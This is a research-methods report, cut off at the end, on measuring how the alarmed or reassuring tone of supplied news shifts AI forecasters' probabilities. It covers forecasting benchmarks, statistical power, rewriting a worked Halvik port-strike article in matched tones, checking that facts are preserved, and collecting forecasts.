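ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of each question. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's own Brier score, so a system that beats the market gets a negative figure. The institute then converts the result to the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect forecasts score 100, and a forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores 50. Half of the overall score comes from market questions and half from dataset questions. The dataset questions depend mostly on looking up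 data, so the tone of an article probably matters least for them.

Metaculus runs FutureEval three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes each season. In spring 2026, Metaculus released a question every two hours and closed each one after 90 minutes. The 173 bots did their own research and submitted forecasts automatically. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus also gave 99 of the 297 scored questions to ten professional forecasters, or Pros, chosen for their track records. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

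Metaculus then compares two teams. On a yes-or-no question, the human team's forecast is the median of the Pros' forecasts. The bot team's is the median forecast of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. The head-to-head score is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots give the Halvik strike a probability of 0.40, the Pros give it 0.50, and the strike happens, the bots score −22.

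Metaculus also enters 65 bots of its own, which share one short prompt but use different models and sometimes different search services. The prompt includes a news summary and a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Each bot generally makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them.

### Level with the best people

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team lost clearly to the Pros, with a score of −20.0. By spring 2026 its score was −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Pros' lead then narrowed to 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten Pros still outscored every bot.

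ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that several systems had likely matched the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The differences in accuracy between the superforecasters and the systems were not statistically significant for Cassi AI (p = 0.41) or for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16).

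The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, and it compares them with current systems through a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable over time. It also cautions that the two sides' confidence intervals share much of their range, so the data fit a tie better than a win for AI.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts only 57 resolved market questions on the human side of the comparison, all from a single round in July 2024 and none answered by the current systems. The comparison measures how far each side beat the market on its own questions. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, and Cassi AI's was 0.0220 better.

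The published index can also mislead anyone who follows it over time, because it adds the market's average Brier score back in. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi AI had 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts in between, and their index fell because the market did worse on the questions added to the pool.

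Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the parity claim. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. If it is right, the 2024 baseline understates what superforecasters can do, and AI systems have had two years to improve while that baseline stayed fixed.

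FutureEval addresses part of this objection. Its Pros provide a new human comparison each season. They see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions, and in summer 2026 they finished almost level with the bots. The questions resolve within months, though, so the result is weak evidence about longer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but a search in early December found no results from it.

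Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions. Alexander sees the open problem as how far that success extends to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Whether or not AI forecasters match top humans, the emotional tone of supplied news could still have a large effect on their forecasts.

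### What a five-point shift costs

Suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster answers p. With probability q the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Even a perfect estimate of the probability would score q(1 − q) on average, because the outcome is uncertain. Giving a probability p other than q adds (p − q)² to that average. Because the error is squared, a small error adds very little.

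If q is 0.30, a forecaster that answers 0.30 has an expected score of 0.2100. If alarmed coverage raises its answer to 0.35, the expected score becomes 0.2125, which is only 0.0025 worse.

Detecting a difference of that size takes many questions because outcomes vary so much. When the event does not happen, answering 0.35 scores 0.0325 worse than answering 0.30, and when it does happen, 0.35 scores 0.0675 better. These differences average 0.0025, with a standard deviation of about 0.046. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that average at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about (2.8 × 0.0458 / 0.0025)² questions, or roughly 2,600.

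Even the figure of 2,600 questions assumes that the tester has both forecasts for every question and that the outcomes are independent. If the alarmed and reassuring articles went with different sets of questions, the tester would need about 66,000 questions in each set. FutureEval had around 166 yes-or-no questions in spring 2026, and at that rate it would take about sixteen seasons, or more than five years, to reach 2,600. ForecastBench releases that many market questions in about five months, but some take years to resolve. Comparing the two forecasts with each other takes far fewer questions, because the outcomes no longer add noise.

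In some cases, no number of outcomes would be enough to detect a tone effect from scores. Suppose the forecaster answers 0.325 after the alarmed version and 0.275 after the reassuring one, and the true probability q is still 0.30. The tone effect is five percentage points, but both answers are 0.025 from q and have the same expected score. Tone can even improve a score. If the forecaster would otherwise answer 0.25, an alarmed article that raises the answer to 0.30 makes it more accurate, even though the tone adds no evidence.

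The loss in accuracy is also small compared with the gaps between leading forecasters. An unjustified rise of five percentage points on every market question would add about 0.0025 to Cassi AI's Brier score if its forecasts were otherwise unbiased. Its index would fall from 76.6 to about 76.0, still above the superforecasters' 75.6. On FutureEval's scale, moving a forecast from 0.30 to 0.35 lowers the score by about 0.56 points on average. That is twice the Pros' summer lead, but Metaculus put the 95 per cent confidence interval for the spring score at −4.87 to 2.37, so a change of 0.56 would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

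Tone affects scores even less on many market questions. According to Dominus, half have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, where the same shift in log-odds changes the probability less. If 0.31 were correct, the Halvik forecaster's move from 0.31 to 0.40 would add 0.0081 to its expected Brier score. If 0.03 were correct, the same shift in log-odds would move the forecast only to 0.044 and add about 0.0002.

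Even the effect of supplying news is hard to detect in FutureEval. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research setups. The bot that used the news service AskNews averaged 3.23 points, with an interval from −0.29 to 6.76, which overlapped with the interval for a bot that did no research. The overlap does not prove that the two bots were equally good. But if a whole season's results can't clearly separate them, they are unlikely to reveal the effect of a change in how the news is worded.

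### When accuracy follows the article

The November 2026 experiment with invented news reports shows that an average can completely hide a change in the direction of forecasts. Zhang and Stadie had set each report's direction beforehand, so that direction was right about half the time. The table gives the share of stock forecasts with the correct direction.

| Direction argued by the invented report | Without the report | With the report |
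|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong (87 questions) | 50% | 15% |
| Turned out right (96 questions) | 46% | 86% |
| All 183 questions | 48% | 52% |

The overall change of four points could be due to chance, but the changes in the two groups are very large. Zhang and Stadie found the same pattern on share-price questions from ForecastBench, where accuracy fell by 25 points when the report was wrong, rose by 29 when it was right, and changed by less than two overall. The size of the errors was a slightly better warning sign than the direction. In the main stock test, the average error grew by 0.27 percentage points, on returns of a few per cent.

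Tone alone would probably move forecasts much less than these invented facts did, but an average could hide its effect in the same way.

Comparing the accuracy of existing tournament forecasts when the tone of ordinary news coverage pointed toward the outcome with their accuracy when it pointed away would not isolate the effect of tone. Articles with an alarmed tone tend to report alarming facts, so a forecaster that ignored tone completely would also do better when the coverage pointed toward the outcome. Zhang and Stadie could interpret the same kind of split because they had forecasts for the same questions with and without the report.

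### A market price in the prompt

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters also see a market price from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, and that three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better. In a stricter test, 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market. The scoring rule uses the price on the due date, which is more recent and more accurate than the one forecasters saw, so the standard is harder than Dominus suggests in describing this as losing to the price they were shown.

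The institute has run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored about 68 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 0.5 every time. These models lack the tools that tournament entrants can use, so an entrant with good search would probably lose less without the price.

A market price can hide tone sensitivity because it gives the forecaster something to rely on other than the article. A system that copies the price has a tone effect of zero, even if it would respond strongly to tone without the price. Partial reliance on the price also reduces the tone effect. Suppose the Halvik forecaster would forecast 0.40 and 0.31 from the two articles alone, the market price is 0.35, and the forecaster gives the price 90 per cent of the weight in log-odds. Its forecasts become 0.355 and 0.346, and the tone effect shrinks from nine percentage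 points to less than one.

It is unclear how many entrants rely on the price this heavily. Dominus examined 531 sets of forecasts, and 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. One leading anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67 per cent of questions. But a system that forecasts well on its own will also produce forecasts close to an accurate price, and Dominus warns that the resemblance does not show how a system reached its answer.

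A system that can search may still use a market price that was left out of its prompt. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which the AI system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A FutureEval bot could find such prices too, even though Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts.

Good Judgment also argues that a system anchored to markets will overreact to prominent news whenever markets do. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply a much higher chance that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. This example is not evidence about tone, because the company chose it afterward and a bank failure is a fact. But it suggests that a tone test that supplies the same market price with both versions of an article would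 miss any reaction to tone already in the price, because that reaction would affect both forecasts equally.

### Adding a tone test to a tournament

The easiest place to start testing for tone sensitivity would be the bots that Metaculus runs itself. Their prompt already has a place for a news summary, so Metaculus could insert an alarmed version in some runs and a reassuring version with the same facts in others, keeping everything else the same. It could leave these extra forecasts out of the competition. The bots already forecast several times per question, and saving each answer separately would help to estimate how much forecasts vary when the prompt stays the same.

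Such a test would cover dozens of models with one prompt and one set of questions. Metaculus could then check whether more accurate models have smaller tone effects, which accuracy scores alone can't show. It could measure the tone effects immediately, before the questions resolve.

Outside entrants are harder to test because they find their own news. An organiser could supply the article and ask entrants to switch off search, but the result would then apply only to the forecasting stage. If search stayed on, the system might find the original article as well as the rewritten one. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, so one rewritten article would be a smaller part of what the winning bots read.

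ForecastBench could help measure how much supplying a market price reduces the effect of tone on forecasts. Its organisers have already run models with and without the price, and could give each model an alarmed and a reassuring article under both conditions. If the tone effect were nine points without the price and one point with it, the price would be the main reason the effect is small in the usual setup. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard for models without the price, but it could still run the comparison separately.

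Either tournament could also save the articles that systems retrieve, along with the date and the forecast. After the questions resolve, researchers could use these records to measure how far tone should move a forecast. Few other projects collect so many dated forecasts on questions with known outcomes.

An organiser who published how much tone changes each system's forecasts would also need to publish how much those forecasts change when the facts do. Otherwise an entrant could score perfectly on tone by ignoring the article.

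## Choosing questions and writing versions of an article that differ only in tone

Most of the work in a tone test is choosing the questions and writing the article versions, before the model makes any forecasts. Unsuitable questions can hide a real effect of tone. If a rewrite also changes a fact, the forecast can shift because of that fact, and the shift can be mistaken for an effect of tone.

### Choosing the questions

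The answer to a question must not be in the model's training data. If a model learned in training that the Halvik dockworkers went on strike, it will give a probability close to 1 whatever the tone of the article. A tester who uses real events therefore needs questions that resolve after the model's training cutoff. Questions written after the model's release are safer still, because developers do not always state the cutoff precisely. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used only such questions to test a model they had trained, and limited the news search to articles from before the date of each question.

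The dates on web pages are a weak safeguard. Lu and Zhang relied on the date a crawler collected each article, because the stated dates in their archive of news from 2024 and 2025 ran from 1995 to 2029.

The forecast after the neutral version should also be well away from 0 and 1, say between 0.15 and 0.85. In log-odds, the gap between 0.31 and 0.40 is about the same size as that between 0.05 and 0.07, but rounding to the nearest 0.05 would hide the second gap completely. Some models' answers are even coarser. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), 70 per cent of the 960 probabilities that the open model Qwen3.8-27B stated were either 0.05 or 0.95.

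A few trial runs will show which questions qualify, but the tester should not reuse those runs as data. A question that usually gets a forecast of 0.10 may get 0.20 in one trial by chance and qualify. Later forecasts would then tend to be closer to 0.10, and the tester could mistake the drop for an effect of the article.

These limits exclude many questions. In about fourteen months of ForecastBench releases, Lu and Zhang found 734 resolved questions that news could plausibly have influenced. If half of them had market prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, as Dominus found for current market questions, fewer than 400 would remain. The remaining questions should span several subjects, because Karkar and Chopra found that added news improved forecasts in some fields and worsened them in others.

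The set also needs some outcomes that most people consider good, some bad and some neutral. Several people should rate each outcome without seeing the articles, and the tester should drop any question on which they disagree. The three groups also need similar starting forecasts. Disasters are usually less likely than routine events, so without this matching, a difference in results between bad and good outcomes could be due to the lower starting forecasts for the bad ones.

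Four kinds of question are enough to distinguish the four patterns a tone effect could take. Suppose the neutral version of an article moves the forecast from 0.55 to 0.65 on two questions, one about a bad outcome and one about a good one, and from 0.45 to 0.35 on another two, again one of each. The table shows the forecast after the alarmed version, if alarm shifts it by about 0.2 in log-odds.

| If alarm... | Bad outcome, neutral forecast 0.65 | Good outcome, neutral forecast 0.65 | Bad outcome, neutral forecast 0.35 | Good outcome, neutral forecast 0.35 |
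|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises bad outcomes and lowers good ones | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| raises whatever the article discusses | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| makes the article less believed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

No two rows are the same. Outcomes that are neither good nor bad provide a further check, because forecasts of them would stay unchanged only under the first pattern.

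The design works because the article moves every forecast away from 0.5. The Halvik article, by contrast, moved the strike forecast toward 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.40. A loss of trust in the article and a push toward the extremes would then both lower the forecast, so the tester could not tell which had happened. The question about holding the ballot avoided this problem, but its forecast ended at 0.90, which is too high. A question about whether turnout will exceed 80 per cent might be better.

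### Asking each question in its opposite form

A forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but they often don't. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, claims from a simulated social network and then the opposite claims. The model's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to 1.18 on average. In a controlled set of 24 invented situations, three small models had gaps two to ten times as large as the change caused by an ordinary paraphrase.

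Stronger forecasters have the same problem. Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with news search on real forecasting questions and measured a mean squared gap of 0.047, or a typical gap of about 0.22. Averaging ten runs of each question removed less than half of the inconsistency, so chance variation does not explain all of it.

If alarmed writing strengthens a model's tendency to answer yes, the strike forecast will rise even though the model does not treat a strike as more likely. Asking the opposite question can reveal this. "Will the port of Halvik reach 1 March without a dockworkers' strike?" has the same closing date and conditions as the original, and its answer is yes exactly when the original answer is no. The two probabilities should therefore sum to 1, and a higher sum suggests that the model leans toward yes.

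Let T be the tone effect on the original question and T′ the tone effect on the opposite one. Then:

change in the forecast of a strike = (T − T′) / 2

change in the lean toward yes = (T + T′) / 2

If T is +0.09 and T′ is −0.03, alarm has raised the forecast of a strike by 0.06 and the lean toward yes by 0.03. If both are +0.09, alarm has raised only the lean toward yes.

Questions about good outcomes are still needed alongside the opposite question. An alarmed tone might raise the forecast of a strike by making the strike more prominent, or by making bad outcomes in general seem more likely. Either effect would also lower the forecast of no strike, so telling them apart requires a question about a separate good outcome, such as a signed pay deal.

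In their main test, Imel and Qi worded both outcomes positively, as in "the token is red" and "the token is blue", and they used explicit negation only in a second test. This is a good example to follow because negation can itself cause errors. The tester should also obtain the probabilities in the same way throughout. In *Beyond Calibration*, Qwen3.8-27B's paired answers added up to about 1.05 when the model stated its probabilities as numbers, but only 0.74 when the researchers used the probability of the first token of its answer.

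### Invented or real articles

Inventing the articles lets the tester decide every fact and ensures that no model has learned the outcome in training. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked models to judge claims about invented people. The models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates, which suggests that they had little to rely on except the supplied reports.

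But invented events never resolve, so they can't show how well tone predicts outcomes, and therefore whether a forecaster gives tone the right weight in ordinary news. Real articles can show this, but their tone and facts are harder to separate, and a forecaster with search might find the original. It makes sense to start with invented articles and search switched off, to test whether tone has any effect, and then use real articles on resolved questions to judge whether the effect is too large.

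The closest published design to a direct tone test uses invented text. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) wrote short company earnings announcements and independently varied whether the share price had been rising or falling, whether earnings had beaten or missed expectations, and whether an added comment was positive or negative. One pair of comments was "I feel optimistic about this announcement" and the same sentence with "pessimistic". Khaybullina stated in the prompt that the comment contained no additional facts. Six small open models forecast whether the shares would react positively or negatively the next day, and Khaybullina recorded the relative probability of the two answers.

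Changing the comment from negative to positive raised the score for a positive reaction by 0.2 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the score moved about 10 points when the comment changed and 87 when the earnings changed. In the other five, the comment had a larger effect than the earnings. However, when Khaybullina asked the models directly whether earnings had beaten expectations, four of those five were right only 51 to 64 per cent of the time.

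These results show that an opinion can change small models' answers, but they are weaker evidence about reporting because the tone was in a separate comment, not in the sentences that gave the facts. One comment also said its writer was "upbeat about the shares", which is close to a forecast. The design is still worth copying because it crosses tone with facts, and two of its precautions are worth copying too. Khaybullina ran every announcement with its sections in two orders, and the order alone changed scores by an average of 2 to 11 points. She also swapped the answer labels A and B, which changed the scores of one model, TinyLlama, by an average of 63 points.

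### One article or several

Tone is most likely to change the forecast when the model reads only one article. In one of Lu and Zhang's tests, five invented articles moved the forecast by 0.26 when one of them was the top search result, but by only 0.08 when none of them ranked above seventh. The shift was 0.39 when invented articles made up at least three-quarters of what the model read.

A tester could begin by supplying one article alone to measure how much its tone can change the forecast. The tester could later place the same article among several others in a realistic set, always in the same position, to measure how much its tone changes the forecast in normal use.

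The number of articles and outlets must also stay the same in every version. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of false claims about invented people after reading one report. It accepted 71 per cent after three identical reports from three outlets, and none after the same three reports from a single outlet. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that irrelevant details in the context can make a model's forecasts less consistent with one another by an order of magnitude on their measure. The question, its background, the dates and the layout of the prompt should therefore be identical for every tone.

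### From a list of facts to three versions

Here is a neutral article about Halvik, with more detail than the earlier ones:

> Pay talks between the port of Halvik and its 2,400 dockworkers ended on Tuesday without a deal. The two sides meet again on Monday. The port's latest offer was 3 per cent, according to two people at the talks. The union will hold a strike ballot on 14 February. "A strike is possible, but nobody here wants one," said the union's secretary, Ida Brandt. The union has held three strike ballots since 2011, and no strike followed any of them. The last strike, in 2011, shut the port for nine days.

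The tester first lists what every version must contain, in order:

| Fact | Source and certainty |
|---|---|
| 1. Talks between the port and its 2,400 dockworkers ended on Tuesday without a deal | Stated as fact |
| 2. The two sides meet again on Monday | Stated as fact |
| 3. The port's latest offer was worth 3 per cent | Two unnamed people at the talks |
| 4. The union will hold a strike ballot on 14 February | Stated as fact |
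| 5. A strike is possible, but nobody there wants one | Ida Brandt, union secretary, in a direct quotation |
| 6. No strike followed any of the union's three ballots since 2011 | Stated as fact |
| 7. The last strike, in 2011, shut the port for nine days | Stated as fact |

The next step is to write alarmed, neutral and reassuring versions from this list. The most thorough published instructions for such rewriting come from *MANTIS* (2026), a study of fake-news detection. Under its prompt, the model must keep the names, numbers, dates, negations, causes, sources and expressions of uncertainty, copy any quotation exactly, and add no new consequence or degree of certainty. The prompt in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) is a one-line request for a rewrite in a named emotion.

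The *MANTIS* prompt needs two changes for a forecasting test. It puts most emphasis on an article's central claims, but a forecaster may depend on a minor one, such as a claim about past ballots. The tester should therefore supply a full list of the claims and require every version of the article to include them all. The prompt also strengthens only the emotion that suits the event, so it can make bad news grimmer but not more reassuring, and a reassuring version needs its own instruction.

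A reassuring version of an article is harder to write than an alarming one, because the natural way to calm a reader is to give a reason for calm. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026), one of two modes for calming a text has the model add a sentence of background, which could introduce a new fact in a tone test.

The first pair of Halvik articles had problems of this kind. Their opening sentences described the town's mood, and "nine manageable days" implies that the port coped with the last strike. It is safer to express the tone in how the writer addresses the reader, or in a choice between two descriptions of the same thing:

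| Part of the article | Alarmed | Neutral | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Brace for the latest from Halvik. | Here is the latest from Halvik. | Settle in for the latest from Halvik. |
| Monday's meeting | face each other again | meet again | sit down together again |
| Ballot date | a date now looming over the harbour | the date now set for it | a date already in the harbour's diaries |
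| Last strike | nine long days | nine days in total | just nine days |

All other wording, including the quotation, is the same in the three versions, which have 105, 103 and 106 words. The contrast in tone is milder than in the first pair, so the tester will need to confirm that readers notice it.

### The effect of rewriting alone

A tester can edit four phrases by hand in one article, but will probably need language models to rewrite hundreds of articles, and the models tend to change more than the tone. In Lai's experiment on celebrity news, the rewrites kept on average only about half of the named entities, such as people and organisations.

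The set therefore needs a fourth version, in which the same model rewords the neutral article but keeps the tone neutral. Suppose the forecast is 0.38 after the neutral article and 0.42 after both the alarmed version and the reworded neutral one. Without the fourth version, the tester might attribute the four-point rise to alarm, when new wording alone produced the same rise.

Even a trivial edit can change a forecast. As a control, Khaybullina varied an irrelevant detail, the colour of an office, and the models' scores changed by an average of 1.7 to 7.5 points.

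Several models should do the rewriting, and none of them should be the forecaster under test. A single model may repeat the same few words to convey alarm, and the forecaster might respond to those words rather than to alarm in general. Each rewriter should produce every version of every article. If one rewrites the articles about strikes and another rewrites those about elections, the tester cannot separate the effect of the rewriter from the effect of the subject.

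### Changes in certainty

Rewriting often changes how certain a statement sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings as news, and had another model compare the certainty of each rewrite with the original. Certainty changed in 44.3 to 75.3 per cent of rewrites, depending on the rewriter. On average, it rose in about 40 per cent and fell in about 25 per cent. Two of the rewriters switched to phrases typical of science journalism, such as "scientists have discovered", and dropped hedges.

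Journalists' reports of the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9 per cent of cases, although the journalists may have had extra information. The news genre is not the only cause, because the models also changed the certainty in 38 to 64 per cent of cases when they only had to paraphrase the finding. The problem persisted in larger models, with Claude Opus 4.7 changing the certainty in 56 per cent of news rewrites and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70 per cent.

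The danger in a tone test is that the alarmed and reassuring versions will differ in certainty. If "may" becomes "will" only in the alarmed version, the tester will mistake a justified rise in the forecast for an effect of tone. The error mostly cancels if both versions contain the change, because the tester subtracts one forecast from the other.

Better instructions help only partly. When Belem and colleagues added requests to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the certainty unchanged, the average rate for news fell from 64 to 42 per cent. Increases and decreases became about equally common. That balance reduces the bias over many articles, but many individual pairs remain mismatched.

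Changes were rarer in longer texts. In academic abstracts, the certainty changed for 15 to 25 per cent of the claims that appeared in both the original and the new version. If each of the seven Halvik facts independently had the same chance of changing in certainty, only 13 to 32 per cent of rewrites would leave all seven unchanged, so a tester should expect to repair most first drafts.

### A failed rewrite and its repair

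Suppose a model returns this as the alarmed version:

> Halvik is on the brink. Pay talks between the port and its 2,400 furious dockworkers collapsed on Tuesday after the port offered just 3 per cent. The two sides meet again on Monday. The union will hold a strike ballot on 14 February. "A strike is possible," warned its secretary, Ida Brandt. The last strike, in 2011, crippled the port for nine days.

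The simplest automatic check is to compare names and numbers. Metales and colleagues used such a comparison to find copied news stories. Their entity-novelty score is the share of a later text's names, dates, numbers and quotations that do not appear in the earlier one:

novelty = items found only in the later text / all items in the later text

A score of 0 means that the later text adds no new items. The method treated any text scoring below 0.4 as a copy, which included 91 per cent of one model's rewrites. The typical rewrite still scored 0.21, even though the prompt instructed the model to keep every fact, name and number. Some differences may be harmless, because the method counts a shortened quotation or a reworded date as new.

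All ten names, dates and numbers in the failed Halvik rewrite also appear in the neutral article, so its novelty score, leaving quotations aside, is a perfect 0. Metales and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with the example that "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same entities. It helps a little to also check the neutral article's items against the rewrite. Of its eleven items, only "three" is missing, which shows that the rewrite has lost the history of past ballots. But the comparison still cannot detect "furious", "collapsed" or the missing source for the 3 per cent offer.

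Another approach is to check whether each text supports the claims of the other. Wu, Guo and Hooi (*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, 2024, first released in 2023) used an early version of this check for SheepDog, their fake-news detector. They had GPT-3.5 summarise the central claim of one article and assess whether the other article entailed it, meaning that the claim must be true if the article is. They ran the check in both directions on two collections of news, and GPT-3.5 found entailment in 86.20 to 89.22 per cent of pairs.

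That result gives little assurance for a tone test. Wu and colleagues checked only the rewrites in an objective tone, although they also produced sensational and emotionally triggering ones. GPT-3.5 both wrote the articles and judged them, and the check covered only the central claim. In their example of how well rewriting preserves content, the objective version adds "allegedly" to a plain statement and ends with a conclusion that is not in the original.

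The check is more useful when the tester applies it to every item on the fact list. A judge first decides whether the rewrite supports each of the seven facts, which catches omissions. It then decides whether the list supports each sentence of the rewrite, which catches additions. For the failed version, this process should find seven problems:

| Failed rewrite | What changed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
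| "on the brink" | Claims that a strike is close | "Brace for the latest from Halvik" |
| "furious dockworkers" | Adds a claim about the workers' feelings | Delete "furious" |
| Talks "collapsed" after the offer | Implies that the talks are over and suggests a cause | "ended on Tuesday without a deal" |
| Offer of 3 per cent | Loses its source | Restore the neutral article's sentence about the offer, with its source, after Monday's meeting |
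| "A strike is possible," warned Brandt | Cuts the half of the quotation that says nobody wants one | Restore the full quotation and "said" |
| No mention of past ballots | Loses the base rate | Restore the sentence |
| "crippled the port" | Suggests damage beyond the closure | "shut the port for nine long days" |

Most of these edits also make the article sound more alarmed, so a model asked for an alarmed tone could easily make them. Tahmasebi and colleagues found similar problems when they checked sentiment rewrites by hand, and altered quotations caused most of the failures among the negative rewrites. Liu and colleagues treated a shift of sentiment as a separate kind of edit from changes to figures, causes or company names, and a tester should do the same.

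Length and order are easy to check. The failed version has 63 words, compared with 103 in the neutral one, and it mentions the pay offer before it mentions Monday's meeting. Shortening is common in machine rewrites, and one model in Metales and colleagues' study kept only about 75 per cent of the original length. A reasonable rule is to keep every version within 5 per cent of the neutral one's length, with the facts in the same order.

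Certainty should be checked separately, and the method that Belem and colleagues used is a good starting point. The judge saw two texts labelled only A and B and rated on a five-point scale which one sounded more certain. It then repeated the comparison with the order reversed, and the pair counted as a tie if the two answers favored different texts. In a tone test, the judge should compare one fact at a time, because an alarmed article as a whole might sound more certain even when none of its claims is stated with more certainty. It should also compare the alarmed version directly with the reassuring one, since the tone effect is the difference between the forecasts made from those two versions.

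People still have to check some of the judge's work. Two annotators in *MANTIS* compared 60 rewrites with their originals and found the factual claims preserved in 58 and the intended change present in 57. A language model other than the one that had written the text also judged each pair. Its agreement with the annotators on whether the claims were preserved was 0.79 (Cohen's kappa). With only 60 rewrites, the true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent, and emotion was one of three kinds of change in the sample.

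These repairs restore all seven facts in their original order, but they leave the article less alarmed than intended. Adding "face each other again" and "a date now looming over the harbour" from the earlier table completes the alarmed version. The tester should then repeat all the checks, because a repair can introduce a new error. If one version still fails, the tester should remove all versions of that article so that every tone has the same set of articles. The tester must make these decisions before anyone sees the forecasts, or they might look harder for faults in articles that gave unwelcome results.

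### Checking the tone with readers

The last check is whether readers notice the difference in tone. They see the alarmed and reassuring versions side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and say which sounds more alarmed. If the tone did not differ, at least nine of ten readers would pick the version meant to sound alarmed only about 1 per cent of the time by chance. At least eight would do so about 5 per cent of the time, which is too often for a tester checking hundreds of articles.

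A second group of readers should say which version states its facts with more certainty. If the versions match, the votes should split about evenly, but a five-to-five split among ten readers would be weak evidence of a match because people often disagree about certainty. In Belem and colleagues' study, agreement among 129 readers was only about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tester should therefore combine the votes over many articles. If 70 per cent of all votes name the alarmed version as more certain, the rewriting instructions need more work, even if no single article looks wrong.

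Readers should also rate the tone of each version separately, for example from −3 for very reassuring to +3 for very alarmed. If the alarmed, neutral and reassuring Halvik versions average +1.8, +0.1 and −0.4, the reassuring version barely differs from the neutral one, and the tester would mostly be measuring the effect of alarm. Reassuring phrases such as "Settle in for the latest from Halvik" may be too weak, and the tester would need to strengthen them without adding a factual reason for calm.

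## Running the test and calculating the effect

Once the articles have passed their checks, the tester collects the forecasts. The alarmed and reassuring runs should differ only in the article, and the tester needs enough runs to distinguish an effect of tone from ordinary variation between runs.

### Collecting the forecasts

Every forecast needs its own session with no memory of earlier ones. A model that has just answered 0.38 after the alarmed version may repeat that number after the reassuring one, or adjust its answer because it can compare the two versions. Jhang gave each call its own context and ran command-line agents in new, empty directories. If an agent's log contained a tool call, Jhang discarded the attempt and repeated it.

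The tester should mix the versions in random order, because services can change during a test. Jhang had to restart a pilot when the software around some of the models updated itself partway through. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how further training changes a model's behaviour and found that results for an unmodified model varied by up to about three percentage points between server instances. A tester who collected all the forecasts from the alarmed versions on Monday and all those from the reassuring versions on Tuesday could mistake such a difference for an effect of tone.

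The prompt, the model version and the stated forecast date must stay the same. A strike before 1 March becomes less likely with each day that passes without one, so every prompt should give the same date even if the runs take a week. The reasoning setting also matters, because a tone effect measured in one mode may not hold in the other. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice that was 75 per cent harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers to questions about self-interest looked like those of a model trained only on good advice, but with reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often.

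In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. A tester who lowered the temperature would also be measuring a different forecaster from the one people use.

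For each question, the tester collects forecasts under these conditions:

| Input | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
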